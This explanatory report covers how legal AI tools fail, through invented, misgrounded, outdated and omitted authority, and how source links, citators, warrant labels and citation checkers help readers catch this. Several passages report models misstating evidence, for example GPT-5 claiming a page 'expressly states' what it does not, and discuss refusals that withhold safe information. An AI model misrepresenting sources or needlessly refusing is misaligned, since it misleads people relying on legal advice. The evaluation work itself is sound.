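# Source links, confidence scores and reviewer notes as safeguards in AI legal advice

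## How AI legal answers fail and what a reader needs to check

Legal AI systems can display source links, confidence scores and reviewer notes beside their answers to help readers spot mistakes. Lawyers, court staff and people without a lawyer now ask these systems legal questions. The systems run on large language models, which are programs that learn statistical patterns from large amounts of text and use them to write new text. Their writing is equally fluent whether the law in it is right or wrong, so readers need another way to tell.

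A provenance indicator shows where a statement comes from, usually by linking to a case, statute or passage. A confidence score is a number, label or phrase that gives the system's estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct. An examiner-style note, which is a descriptive label and not an established term, is a comment on what the answer omits, misstates or assumes.

### An appeal deadline

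Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, a paper on how to evaluate legal AI, give an example of an error that is hard to spot. A person who has lost a federal civil case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. The system answers yes and cites Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure. The rule is real and sets a 30-day limit for ordinary civil appeals. But Rule 4(a)(1)(B) allows 60 days when a party is the United States or a federal agency, such as the Department.

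The correct answer is 60 days. A person who reads the wrong answer on day 40 may give up an appeal they still have 20 days to file. That wrong answer, with the same citation, would have been right in a case against a private company.

### From question to answer

A chatbot that relies on its language model alone answers without consulting any documents. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a closed-book exam. If a user asks when the Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education*, the chatbot produces a year from patterns it learned in training. The year will probably be right for a case this famous, but the training text may have held little or nothing about an obscure one, and the model can still produce a plausible year.

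Retrieval-augmented generation lets a language model draw on retrieved documents when it answers a question. The system first turns the question into a search query, often a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looks for similar documents in a collection of cases, statutes or commentary. It may then filter the results or extract passages from them. Finally, it gives the model those passages and the original question, and the model uses both to write an answer, usually with links. Products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two companies that dominate American legal research, work this way. General chatbots have moved in the same direction. According to Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), a benchmark of legal research products, ChatGPT searches the open web by default, while legal products often search only their own databases.

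Retrieval reduces errors but does not eliminate them, and Magesh and colleagues give reasons specific to law. Search systems mostly match wording, but a passage with the right words may come from the wrong state or decade, or may apply only under a condition the user does not meet. Some questions have no single document that answers them. Where a general rule has an exception, the model may have been trained on far more text about the rule, and its answer may reflect that training instead of the retrieved passage. The 30-day and 60-day limits are an example of such a rule and exception.

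Mistakes in the two steps can also compound. Magesh and colleagues asked LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The search returned a real opinion by another judge, and the model described it as one of Wilgarten's.

### Kinds of error

The examples in the table below come from court records and tests. *AI Hallucination Cases* (Charlotin) is a public database of court decisions about AI-generated errors. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tests research tools on state unemployment law, and Vals AI's *Vals Legal AI Report* covers document work such as finding clauses in contracts. The last column is partly based on *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), a guide from Free Law Project, a non-profit that publishes US court records.

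| Error | Example | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), as Charlotin records, lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. | A search for the case in a court database |
| Misgrounded citation | Magesh and colleagues received an answer from Westlaw's tool that cited a Supreme Court case for the opposite of its holding. | A careful reading of the cited source |
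| Outdated law | Lexis+ AI gave Magesh and colleagues an abortion-law test that the Supreme Court had discarded in 2022. | A citator, a service that shows whether a court has overruled a case or a legislature has amended a statute |
| Wrong jurisdiction | Afane and colleagues found two answers about one state's law that cited another state's code. | A check of which court or legislature the source comes from |
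| Omission | Vals AI asked four tools for all text disclaiming warranties in a contract document, and none found all three clauses. | Fresh research on the question |

These kinds of failure overlap. Magesh and colleagues count a source from the wrong jurisdiction as misgrounded, because it does not support the statement for this user. The outdated abortion-law answer linked to a real case that no court had overturned, but that case described the *Casey* decision, which the Supreme Court had since overruled. A reader who checked only the linked case would have found nothing wrong with its status.

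Citations can also contain smaller errors. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) sorted errors from real court filings. Besides invented and misrepresented cases, they found wrong page numbers, altered quotations, and real reference numbers attached to the wrong case name. In one Pennsylvania filing, a lawyer cited a state court decision under a number that belongs to a federal case from New York.

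An invented case is the easiest of these to catch, because a search for it finds nothing. A misgrounded citation refers to a real source, so the reader has to open the source, understand it, judge its authority and compare it with the statement. Magesh and colleagues therefore consider misgrounded citations potentially more dangerous than fabrication. In the interview study *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender describes finding such errors in the paid Westlaw and Lexis tools when asking questions such as whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity. The answer may describe a split among the courts and cite a case for the conditions that apply, but the case turns out not to support the description.

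Taranukhin and Shwartz add that a system may present a dissent as binding law, ignore the stage a case has reached, accept a user's false assumption, or give confident advice when it lacks a decisive fact. They treat all of these as failures of legal warrant. A statement has legal warrant when an authority exists, applies, is current, has the status claimed for it and supports the statement.

Omissions differ from everything else in the table because the answer contains no trace of them. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, separates errors of commission, which appear in the output and can be checked against the record, from errors of omission, such as a controlling case that the system missed. To find a missing case, someone has to redo the work the tool was supposed to do. Williams concludes that review of the output "cannot discharge the duty, even in principle". This holds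 for a reader who has only the answer to go on. An experienced appellate lawyer would probably notice that the losing party had sued a federal agency and think of the 60-day rule, but only because the lawyer already knew the rule.

The deadline answer is both misgrounded and incomplete because it applies a rule to facts that the rule does not govern and leaves out the rule that does. A person without legal training could find Rule 4(a)(1)(A), confirm that it is in force and see the number 30 in it, but none of these checks would reveal either error.

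### How often the tools are wrong

Magesh and colleagues ran the first systematic test of commercial legal research tools in spring 2024. They wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so they could not choose questions based on the results. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on a jurisdiction or a date, 22 contained a false premise and 30 asked for simple facts. They put the questions to Lexis+ AI, to two Thomson Reuters products (Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI), and to OpenAI's GPT-4 without a database. They marked the answers by hand. A separate marker re-marked 48 of them and agreed with the original label on 85.4%.

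An answer counted as hallucinated if it was false or misgrounded, and as incomplete if the tool refused to answer or gave no sources. Westlaw's tool hallucinated on about 33% of the questions, and Lexis+ AI and Practical Law each did so on just over one in six. All three commercial tools hallucinated less than GPT-4. Lexis+ AI gave accurate, properly sourced answers 65% of the time, Westlaw's tool about 42% and Practical Law about 19%. Practical Law's low figure comes mostly from incomplete answers, since it searches only articles by the company's own lawyers. Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which leaves more room for false statements and takes the reader longer to check.

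These figures are now out of date. The hallucination rate was also probably lower than the share of answers that could mislead a reader, because Magesh and colleagues marked incomplete answers as correct if what they said was true. Many omissions would therefore have passed as correct.

Scores were higher in Vals AI's legal research test, which collected answers in July 2025. Law firms supplied 200 questions with reference answers, and at least two lawyers or law librarians marked each response without knowing which product it came from. Three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) were 78% to 81% accurate, and ChatGPT was 80% accurate. The AI products scored 74% to 78% overall, compared with 69% for lawyers working without generative AI. The overall score was weighted 50% for accuracy, 40% for source quality and 10% for presentation. Answers to questions that involved more than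 one jurisdiction scored 14 points lower on average.

The test was easier than practice in one respect, because some questions included instructions on which body of law to search. Vendors could also withdraw before publication, and none of the market leaders appears in the benchmarking report, according to *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*, an October 2025 news report.

Afane and colleagues did test the market leaders, with much worse results. They asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance, such as whether a given state may deduct food stamp debts from unemployment benefits. Westlaw's survey tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%, but the two failed in opposite directions:

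- Lexis+ AI had a recall of 0.29, meaning that it found only 29% of the provisions that the answer key listed. Its typical error was omission.
- Westlaw's tool found 91% of them but also answered yes 596 times where the key said no, against 97 times for Lexis+ AI. For Alaska it cited provisions on food stamps and child support that give no power to make the deduction.

Lexis+ AI's answers also depended on how a user asked. When Afane and colleagues asked 24 of the questions about three states at a time instead of all fifty at once, 12 of the answers changed.

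Experts working by hand also miss provisions, and the answer key had gaps as a result. Attorneys at the US Department of Labor had compiled it over more than six months, but a research tool called STARA found 135 provisions that they had missed. STARA's accuracy rose from 83% to 92% once Afane and colleagues counted these as correct. Some of these researchers had helped to build STARA, and they rechecked only its errors in full, so the comparison with the commercial tools is not quite even. When they checked a sample of 47 apparent false alarms from Westlaw's tool, though, only 5 turned out to be correct.

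The figures of 65%, 80% and 58% don't show a trend, because the tests used different products, questions and marking, and a fifty-state survey is harder than a question about one named jurisdiction. But a user of any of these products would have met wrong or unsupported answers often enough to need a way of catching them.

Tests of the underlying models gave similar results. Liu and colleagues gave 92 drafting requests to eight generations of ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations. The share that was invented or attached to the wrong case fell from about 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.23% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which take more work to verify.

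Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, examined one way misgrounded citations may arise. Demir added the option "none of these" to multiple-choice questions about what a cited case had decided, and in 1,670 of them replaced the correct choice with a similar one from another case. Six general-purpose language models, tested in October 2026 and mostly among their vendors' cheaper models, picked a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of the altered questions. When a search doesn't return the right authority, a model may well choose the most similar one it did return.

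### What reaches the courts

Charlotin's database counts decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-generated falsehoods. It held 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it held 2,334 by 23 November. Hicks reports that most of them involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reports that a separate British list by the barrister Matthew Lee reached 100 confirmed or suspected cases in October.

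The total keeps growing, but more slowly. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth, which was not yet over. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better models and tools, and does not consider the overall number large. The counts for recent quarters may still rise a little, since Charlotin adds older decisions as they are found.

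The mix of errors matters more for a reader than the total. Demir counted 2,203 matters in the database on 19 October, and in 933, about 42%, someone had cited a real authority for something it does not support. Many of those filings also contained invented cases, as the filings in *Mata v. Avianca* did. The database is a poor guide to omissions, because an incident enters it only when a court notices the problem and writes about it, and a fake case name is much easier to notice than a missing exception. If someone wrongly believes that their time to appeal has run out, they file nothing, and no court learns of the error.

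### Appropriate reliance

A perfect reader would accept every right answer and reject every wrong one. Researchers who study how people work with automation call this appropriate reliance, and Williams describes how to measure it with two rates:

- Acceptance rate = correct outputs that the user accepts ÷ all correct outputs
- Catch rate = wrong outputs that the user rejects or corrects ÷ all wrong outputs

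Neither rate means much alone. A reader who accepts every answer has an acceptance rate of 100% and a catch rate of zero, and a reader who rejects every answer has the reverse. The accuracy tests above cannot supply either rate because they measure how often a tool fails and, as Williams observes, not how likely a user is to notice.

The figures below, invented for illustration, are for a system that gives 100 answers, 80 of them right and 20 wrong. In the first row, readers see plain answers. In the second, the designer has added a feature that makes every answer look more trustworthy. In the third, the added feature helps readers tell right answers from wrong ones.

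| Display | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers rejected (of 20) | Acceptance rate | Catch rate | Wrong answers relied on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 60 | 12 | 75% | 60% | 8 |
| Feature that raises trust in every answer | 76 | 4 | 95% | 20% | 16 |
| Feature that separates right from wrong | 72 | 16 | 90% | 80% | 4 |

With the trust-raising feature, readers make the right decision 80 times out of 100, up from 72, but they also rely on 16 wrong answers instead of 8. Correct decisions still increase overall because most of the answers were right to begin with, so extra trust helps more often than it hurts. Whether the feature is worth using depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, since a missed deadline can lose the whole case.

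A link to Rule 4(a)(1)(A) looks the same under a wrong answer to someone who sued the Department of Veterans Affairs as it does under a right answer to someone who sued a private company. Its presence alone could easily reassure readers, who would then accept both answers more often. A confidence score can help readers tell the two apart only if the system is less sure of the wrong one, which depends on calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. An examiner-style note would have to point out that the answer didn't address whether a federal agency was a party to the case.

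## Linking each statement to a source and showing its legal standing

A language model keeps no record of which training text a rule came from, so its citations are unreliable when it answers without searching. Chen and Yin (2026), in *LegalCiteBench*, tested 21 models on recalling or completing case citations without access to any documents, and even the best scored below 7 out of 100. A usable link therefore has to start from a document the system has retrieved, and the system needs a way to connect passages in it to statements in the answer.

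### When the system attaches the source

Systems make this connection at different points:

- **While writing.** The system numbers the retrieved passages and gives them to the model, which puts a passage number after each statement as it writes. Software turns the numbers into links.
- **After writing.** The model drafts the whole answer. The system then takes each statement, searches for a passage that matches it and attaches the best one. Some systems also check each match.
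- **Before writing.** The model first picks quotations out of the retrieved passages, and then writes its answer from those quotations.

The research survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) reports that 58% of methods that use outside documents retrieve them before the model writes, and 18% look for sources afterwards.

Searching for a source after the model has made a statement has a weakness in law, because the system looks for similar text. A wrong statement about appeal deadlines still resembles a real rule about them. Even when "you have 30 days to appeal" is wrong, Rule 4(a)(1)(A) is about as close a match as the search could find.

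Citing while writing can also fail, because nothing requires the model to base a citation number on a particular passage. In the baseline runs of *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026), models asked for supporting text named the right document but gave no passage from it about 13% of the time on biomedical questions, and 5% to 7% of the time on two sets of more general questions.

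The evidence is mixed on whether a system should cite sources while writing an answer or afterwards. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on four datasets, mostly with a small language model. Human raters judged 78% of answers fully supported when the system cited afterwards and 69% when it cited while writing. On a fact-checking dataset, however, citing while writing scored 94% for correctness and citing afterwards scored 75%. Citing while writing also covered only 27% of the sources it should have cited, compared with 74% for citing afterwards. Saxena and colleagues recommend citing afterwards for most high-stakes uses, and citing while writing where precision matters most. Searching for sources made a larger difference than timing. On the same fact-checking dataset, adding a search raised the correctness of citing while writing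 from 27% to 77%.

They did not test quoting first, and none of their datasets consists of legal research questions. Part of the case for quoting first is an earlier finding by Slobodkin and colleagues that it produced fewer unsupported claims than writing the answer and its citations together.

Quoting first also has drawbacks, because some correct answers follow from several provisions read together and no single passage states the conclusion. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding*, the system let the model try again up to three times when a citation was invalid. On one set of general-knowledge questions, the retries failed around 40% of the time, possibly because the documents contained no explicit statement to copy. Yes-or-no questions, such as "do I have 30 days?", had the lowest citation rates in every dataset.

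Quotations can also be too short to include a rule's exceptions. In *LAQuer* (2025), which tests methods for tracing statements to exact passages, a quote-first system wrote about as well as an ordinary one, but the passages it cited averaged 36 characters. A quotation about that long from Rule 4(a)(1)(A) could include "30 days after entry of the judgment" but would omit the exception for cases under Rule 4(a)(1)(B), which appears earlier in the same sentence.

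### The Default Assistant

A default judgment is a ruling for the plaintiff when the defendant does not respond. Court staff still have to check that the plaintiff's papers meet the legal requirements. *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues) describes the Default Assistant, a quote-first system that a Stanford-led team built in consultation with a California court. It reviews lawsuits by debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts and sue to collect them. Case files average about 55 pages, some of them scanned. The assistant checks each file against seven requirements, most of which break down into smaller questions.

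The assistant handles each question as follows:

1. Optical character recognition (OCR), which turns images of pages into text, converts the PDF files and preserves tables and headings.
2. The system splits the text at the original page boundaries, so that a table stays in one piece, and indexes each page for a search by meaning.
3. A search returns the 4 or 10 pages closest in meaning to the question. The number depends on the requirement.
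4. A language model, GPT-4.1, picks out the quotations and tables needed to answer the question.
5. Software looks for each of them in the original file, ignoring spacing and tolerating small differences in wording. It replaces the model's version with text copied from the file, and discards anything it cannot find.
6. GPT-4.1 receives the surviving quotations and tables, and writes a recommendation of "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" with an explanation that cites them.
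7. Each citation links to the PDF page it came from, with the passage highlighted in blue where possible.

The matching step is ordinary text search, so it does not rely on a language model to check its own output. If GPT-4.1 invents a quotation, the search should find no match, and the reader never sees the quotation. If GPT-4.1 changes a few words, the reader sees the original wording instead. An OCR mistake on a scanned page could still reach the reader, which is one reason to show the page itself.

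So the reader can be fairly sure that the quotation exists, but it may not settle the question. To meet one requirement, the complaint must state the date of the debtor's last payment, a sworn declaration must support that date, and the plaintiff must have sued within four years of it. Quoting the date from the complaint shows only that the plaintiff alleged it. Tested on its own, the assistant was right about this requirement 86% of the time and about the debtor's address 89% of the time. Its quotations had all passed the matching step, so the remaining errors must have come from elsewhere, such as the choice of passages or the reasoning from them. Law students who used the assistant in a trial were still more accurate than those who did not.

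Some conclusions have no passage to quote. If the assistant reports that a file lacks a valid sworn declaration, the only proof is the file itself, so the reader has to trust the search or check the pages. Worledge and colleagues rarely saw the search miss a relevant page in the 20 cases they used for development. But a 55-page file is much less to search than all of American law, where a system can quote Rule 4(a)(1)(A) correctly and still fail to retrieve the exception.

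### Legal warrant

Taranukhin and Shwartz offer a more demanding test than whether a quotation exists. Their Claim-Law Authority Warrant (CLAW) framework makes support depend on the user's situation as well as on the text. They write the relation as W(c, a, k), where:

- c is a claim in the answer, such as "you have 30 days to appeal"
- a is the authority for it, or a marker that there is none
- k is the legal context, which includes the jurisdiction, the court, the date, the stage of the case, the type of user and the collection of sources that the system searched

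The test covers only consequential claims, meaning those that could change what a user does if they were false. For example, it covers a specific filing deadline, but usually not a remark that deadlines vary and the user should check local rules.

The relation holds when the authority meets five conditions. In the pilot version of the appeal-deadline example, a court entered judgment for the Department of Veterans Affairs on 1 May 2026, and the answer gives the losing party 30 days to appeal under Rule 4(a)(1)(A). The table applies the conditions to that answer and shows which of the framework's failure modes corresponds to each condition.

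| Condition | Failure mode | The 30-day answer |
|---|---|---|
| The authority exists | Existence | Passes: the rule is real |
| It supports the claim | Attribution | Fails: it supports "ordinary civil appeals are due in 30 days", which is a narrower claim |
| It applies in this context | Jurisdiction; procedural posture (the stage and type of proceeding) | Fails: a federal agency is a party |
| It is current | Temporality | Passes: the rule was in force |
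| It has the status the answer gives it | Authority status | Passes: it is a binding federal rule |

The cited rule puts the deadline at about the end of May, but the user has until 30 June. If the opponent were a private company, k would change and the same claim with the same citation would meet all five conditions. A system therefore can't check a citation once and reuse the result for every later user.

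Two of the framework's eight failure modes are not in the table, and both concern how the system responds. In false-premise compliance, the system accepts a user's mistaken assumption. In epistemic overreach, it gives confident advice when authority is missing or conflicting, or when the facts are unknown. Taranukhin and Shwartz score the response separately from the claims and allow one response to combine several acts: answering, narrowing the claim, asking for a fact, warning, declining and correcting a premise. For the deadline question, a good response gives the 60-day rule, explains why the ordinary 30 days does not apply and asks the user to confirm the parties.

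Seven labels record how far a source supports a claim. Some of the examples below come from the paper, and others extend the deadline case.

| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The source states the claim and its conditions are met | Rule 4(a)(1)(A), for a 30-day deadline between private parties |
| Inferential | The claim follows through a definition, exception or cross-reference | A rule for "agencies", with a separate definition that covers the party |
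| Partial | The source supports a narrower claim or only one part of it | Rule 4(a)(1)(A), for a 30-day deadline against the Department |
| Contradiction | The source makes the claim false | Rule 4(a)(1)(B), for a 30-day deadline against the Department |
| No address | The source covers the topic but not the claim | An agency FAQ about appeals that gives no deadline |
| Out of scope | The source does not apply because of place, date, court, stage or status | A California trial order, for a housing dispute in British Columbia |
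| Unsettled | Valid sources conflict, or none controls | Courts split on how to read a new statute |

The partial label matters most here, because neither "supported" nor "unsupported" fits the 30-day answer. A checker that compares the sentence "Rule 4(a)(1)(A) gives 30 days" with the rule will find a match. The paper argues that CitaLaw, an earlier benchmark that scores how well sentences match their citations, could therefore pass the answer.

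Some unsupported claims do more harm than others, so the framework also defines a weighted error rate:

Weighted error = total weight of claims that are unsupported, too broad or out of scope ÷ total weight of all consequential claims

This example uses invented weights of 1, 2 and 3 for low-, medium- and high-risk claims. An answer makes one claim of each kind, and only the high-risk one, a deadline, is unsupported. That is one claim in three, but the weighted error is 3 ÷ 6, or 50%. Under a separate rule, the answer gets no credit if it states an unsupported deadline as settled law.

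#### The pilot

Taranukhin and Shwartz tried the labels on six questions. Besides the two appeal deadlines, the questions covered a false premise about a Supreme Court dissent, an overruled abortion-law test, a bankruptcy deadline, and a housing deadline with no jurisdiction given. They wrote three answers to each question by hand: a default answer citing a real source on the topic, a broad refusal, and an answer that claimed only what the law supported. The 18 answers yielded 42 claim-authority pairs.

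All 18 answers passed for citing real, relevant sources. Five of the six default answers failed the full warrant test. The sixth, on an appeal against a private company, passed because the default rule was correct there. The six refusals made no unsupported claims, but they all failed on response because they withheld information the system could safely have given, so a tool can't score well by referring every user to a lawyer.

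The pilot shows that the labels can distinguish these answers, but it doesn't measure how often real systems fail, because no deployed system produced the answers and the default ones were designed to cite real sources. The labels still need a second, independent set of annotators. Taranukhin and Shwartz propose a follow-up with 20 to 50 prompts and several public systems. They accept that their case would weaken if warrant scores rarely changed the results of existing tests.

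Labelling a difficult question takes an estimated 30 to 60 minutes of expert time, or 125 to 250 hours for a set of 250. A language model could suggest labels with less expert time, but it may accept a source just because it is on the right topic. Under the proposal, a legal expert would therefore confirm the labels for high-risk claims.

#### What readers would see

The paper proposes a "warrant card" for each answer. For each consequential claim, the card lists the source and exact location, the support label, and the source's status and effective date. It also records the legal context, how the system responded, and why an unsupported claim could cause harm.

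Lawyers might see this as a table. Members of the public would get a plain-language version of what is known, what is assumed and what they need to confirm locally. For the deadline, they could read that the usual limit is 30 days, that 60 days applies here because the Department is a federal agency, and that they should check who the parties were.

The paper proposes warrant cards but does not test them with readers. A card also depends on the system finding the right facts and sources. If the system fails to identify the Department as a federal agency, it could put a "direct support" label on the wrong rule, and the card would make the mistake look more official.

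### Citator flags

A legal statement is warranted only if the law it relies on is current, and lawyers were using citators to check this long before AI. When a court overrules a case, the citator adds a warning to the case's entry, and a research product can show the warning as a coloured flag beside a link. The two main commercial citators in the United States are Shepard's (LexisNexis), which dates from 1873, and KeyCite (Thomson Reuters).

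A court can reject one point in a case and leave the rest valid, so a single flag for the whole case may be too coarse. LexisNexis also puts signals on headnotes, which are editors' summaries of individual points of law within a case.

An ordinary flag can also miss a case that no court has overturned but that relies on an overruled decision. Lexis+ AI's outdated abortion-law answer, described earlier, linked to such a case. LexisNexis (2025) describes a newer warning for this situation, an orange "At Risk" signal for a case that cited another, favourably or neutrally, on a point of law that a third case later overruled. The signal appears with a short explanation in search results and inside the AI assistant. KeyCite has a similar warning, according to vendor material collected in *Westlaw Edge*, a profile by COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing.

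These signals come with paid subscriptions. Hicks reports that Free Law Project is building a free citator and testing it on examples labelled with the help of more than 80 volunteer legal experts. It was not ready in November 2026. Until it is ready, people without a subscription can read a case for free but may not know whether it is still good law.

A citator would not help with the appeal deadline, because Rule 4(a)(1)(A) is in force and should carry no warning.

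### Automated citation checkers

A citation checker looks for bad citations in a finished document. The simplest ones only test whether a case exists. For example, Free Law Project's service for developers compares citations with more than 18 million in its CourtListener database and flags those it can't find. Checking what a case supports is harder, and most newer checkers use a language model to do it.

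#### A benchmark with planted errors

Liu and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,300 short texts to measure how well language models find bad citations. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appellate briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and planted errors in half of them. The errors were invented citations, mismatched case names, wrong page numbers, altered quotations and misstated holdings. The other 300 texts were language models' statements about what a case had decided, and only 42 were correct.

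They tested the checkers on 390 of the texts. Their main checker was an agent, meaning a language model that carries out a series of actions. It listed every citation, quotation and holding in an excerpt and marked each one correct, hallucinated or pending. It then took up to 30 steps to search legal databases and the web, updating the list as it went.

Two measures describe the results. Recall is the share of planted errors that the checker found. Precision is the share of its flags that pointed to a planted error. The F1 score combines the two:

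F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

With GPT-5, the agent had a recall of 84.4% and an F1 score of 55.0%. Rearranging the formula gives the precision:

Precision = F1 × recall ÷ (2 × recall − F1) = 0.550 × 0.844 ÷ (1.688 − 0.550) ≈ 0.41

This agrees with the 40.8% that Liu and colleagues report. Roughly six flags in ten were false alarms. They also tested a newer combination, Anthropic's Claude Code agent with the Opus 4.8 model, which had 76.1% precision, 62.8% recall and an F1 score of 68.8%. The table converts these percentages into approximate counts for a set of documents with 100 planted errors.

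| Checker | Errors found | Errors missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without search tools | 58 | 42 | 100 |
| GPT-5 as an agent | 84 | 16 | 122 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 63 | 37 | 20 |

Claude Code has the better F1 score, but it misses more than twice as many errors as the GPT-5 agent. The better choice depends on the user. A law clerk with a Westlaw subscription and time to look up 206 flags would catch more errors with the GPT-5 agent. Someone without a subscription may be unable to tell a real warning from a false one, and might delete a good case or start ignoring the flags.

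In practice, the share of false alarms could be even higher. About a quarter of the citations in the benchmark contained an error, far more than in a carefully prepared brief. When a document contains fewer real errors, a larger share of the flags will be false. However, the agent also found more than ten typing mistakes by the briefs' human authors, so the answer key probably undercounts its successes slightly.

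Many of the false alarms came from gaps in the data. The test set contained 132 correct citations that could not be found in CourtListener. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as hallucinated, while GPT-5 flagged 25% and found many of the others in other sources. Users would learn more from a display that separates "not found in this database" from "wrong" than from a single red flag.

Wrong page numbers were the hardest errors to catch. GPT-5 caught only 53% of them, compared with 95% of altered quotations and 83% of misstated holdings. Commercial publishers hold much of the page numbering for American cases, and about a fifth of the opinions that the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers.

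#### Checking with the source text

A checker that always had the right text might avoid some of these failures. The law firm Steptoe makes this argument about *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California case in which a lawyer used ChatGPT to improve a brief and then ran it through Claude, Gemini and Grok to check for errors. The court found that 21 of 23 case quotations were invented, and the lawyer paid a $10,000 sanction. Steptoe advises making the model retrieve every source in full and check each quotation and claim against it, preferably with a second model doing the checking.

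Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, tested how well models judge whether a source supports the point it is cited for when they are given the source's text. Verma took real citations from court opinions and legal briefs and altered some of them. In the easy version, the altered citation pointed to an unrelated case. In the hard version, it pointed to the right case but the wrong page. The model received the paragraph containing the citation and the text of the cited page, or of the whole document if the citation gave no page.

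The 14 model configurations caught 93% to 100% of the unrelated cases, but only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. The table gives results for four of the stronger configurations.

| Model | Wrong pages caught, opinions | Correct citations flagged, opinions | Wrong pages caught, briefs | Correct citations flagged, briefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 56% | 12% | 77% | 14% |
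| GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning | 60% | 13% | 82% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37% | 4% | 54% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 11% | 83% | 12% |

At these rates, if a court opinion had 100 citations and five pointed to the wrong page, GPT-5.4 would catch three of the five and wrongly flag about 12 of the other 95. Claude Opus 4.6 would catch about two and wrongly flag about four.

According to Verma, the models missed errors mainly because they accepted pages for being on the right topic. In one example, a brief quoted a rule about reading statements in context, and Verma changed the cited page to one about competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and supplied a supporting sentence that did not appear on the page. In about two-thirds of the errors it missed, GPT-5 wrote that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something it does not, and a lawyer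 who read only that explanation might well believe it.

Verma tried stricter instructions, telling the models to look for the quoted words and not to accept a page just because it covered the right topic. GPT-5 then caught 69% of the incorrect citations to court opinions, up from 56%. But it also wrongly flagged 17% of correct citations, up from 12%, and every other model flagged more correct citations too.

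A simpler check may work for quotations. Most of the wrong-page examples included a direct quotation, and in 92% of those that GPT-5 missed, the quoted words were nowhere on the page. A plain text search like the Default Assistant's would probably have caught most of them. Catching a paraphrase that misstates the law still requires a language model or a human reader.

Verma's results may slightly understate the models' accuracy. Three legal analysts who labelled a sample agreed with the expected answers 84% to 88% of the time, so some of the pages counted as wrong may support the point. Both benchmarks also tested older models, and the best current ones may do better. Neither benchmark covers citations to statutes or court rules, so they don't show whether a checker would catch the mistaken appeal deadline.

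### What current products display

Commercial products now combine source links, citator flags and automated checks. The descriptions below are the vendors' own claims unless another source is named.

**Lexis+ with Protégé** replaced Lexis+ AI in February 2026. In May, LexisNexis (2026) announced Shepard's Verify Trust Markers, which find the citations in a document written by a person or an AI system and flag any that LexisNexis cannot confirm exist. Answers about a user's own files link to the exact passage, spreadsheet row, image or moment in a recording.

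In LawSites' *LexisNexis Expands Lexis+ with Protégé, Adding Agentic Skills, Collaboration Workrooms* (2026), the legal journalist Bob Ambrogi infers from LexisNexis' wording that its Trust Markers do not check whether a case supports the point it is cited for. LexisNexis' *AI Traceability and Verification* (2026), published a month later, sets a higher standard, defining genuine traceability as confirming that a case exists, says what the AI claims and remains good law. A reader who sees a Trust Marker should not assume that it confirms all three.

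Thomson Reuters says its **CoCounsel Legal** checks whether sources support each statement. In February, the company's *CoCounsel Legal Monthly Insider* (2026) described tools for American users that set each statement beside its sources, use AI to assess how well they align, look for gaps or missing context, and link to KeyCite. According to *CoCounsel Legal — June 2026 Releases* (2026), the British version of the checker, Deep Research Verify, highlights supporting passages and flags possible misattributions. A new version of CoCounsel with Verify became generally available in the United States in August (Thomson Reuters, 2026).

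These announcements give no recall or precision for Verify, so it is hard to compare with the checkers in the benchmarks. It has an advantage over the free tools because it can draw on Westlaw's full text and page numbers. Whether it would catch the error in the appeal deadline depends on what it compares. If it tests "an appeal is due within 30 days" against Rule 4(a)(1)(A), the two agree. To find the error, it would have to test "this user has 30 days" against both the rule and the fact that the opponent is a federal agency.

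LOIS, a research tool from Filevine, gives every citation a status and flags unverified cases before filing. Filevine's legal team tested it on 68 filings that had already drawn sanctions from federal courts for invented or misused sources. Among the 2,073 citations in them, the team found 174 serious errors that the lawyers who filed them had missed. The test doesn't show what share of errors LOIS catches, because that would require knowing how many it missed. Sanctioned filings are also likely to contain more errors than ordinary ones, so a lawyer checking a typical brief will probably find fewer real errors among the flags.

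## What readers do with the sources they are shown

A source link can affect how much readers trust an answer, how fast they work and how many errors they catch. It can increase trust and speed without helping readers catch errors, since a reader who trusts every answer with a link will finish quickly and miss any mistakes. Most experiments measure only one or two of these three effects, and few involve legal work.

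### The default-judgment trial

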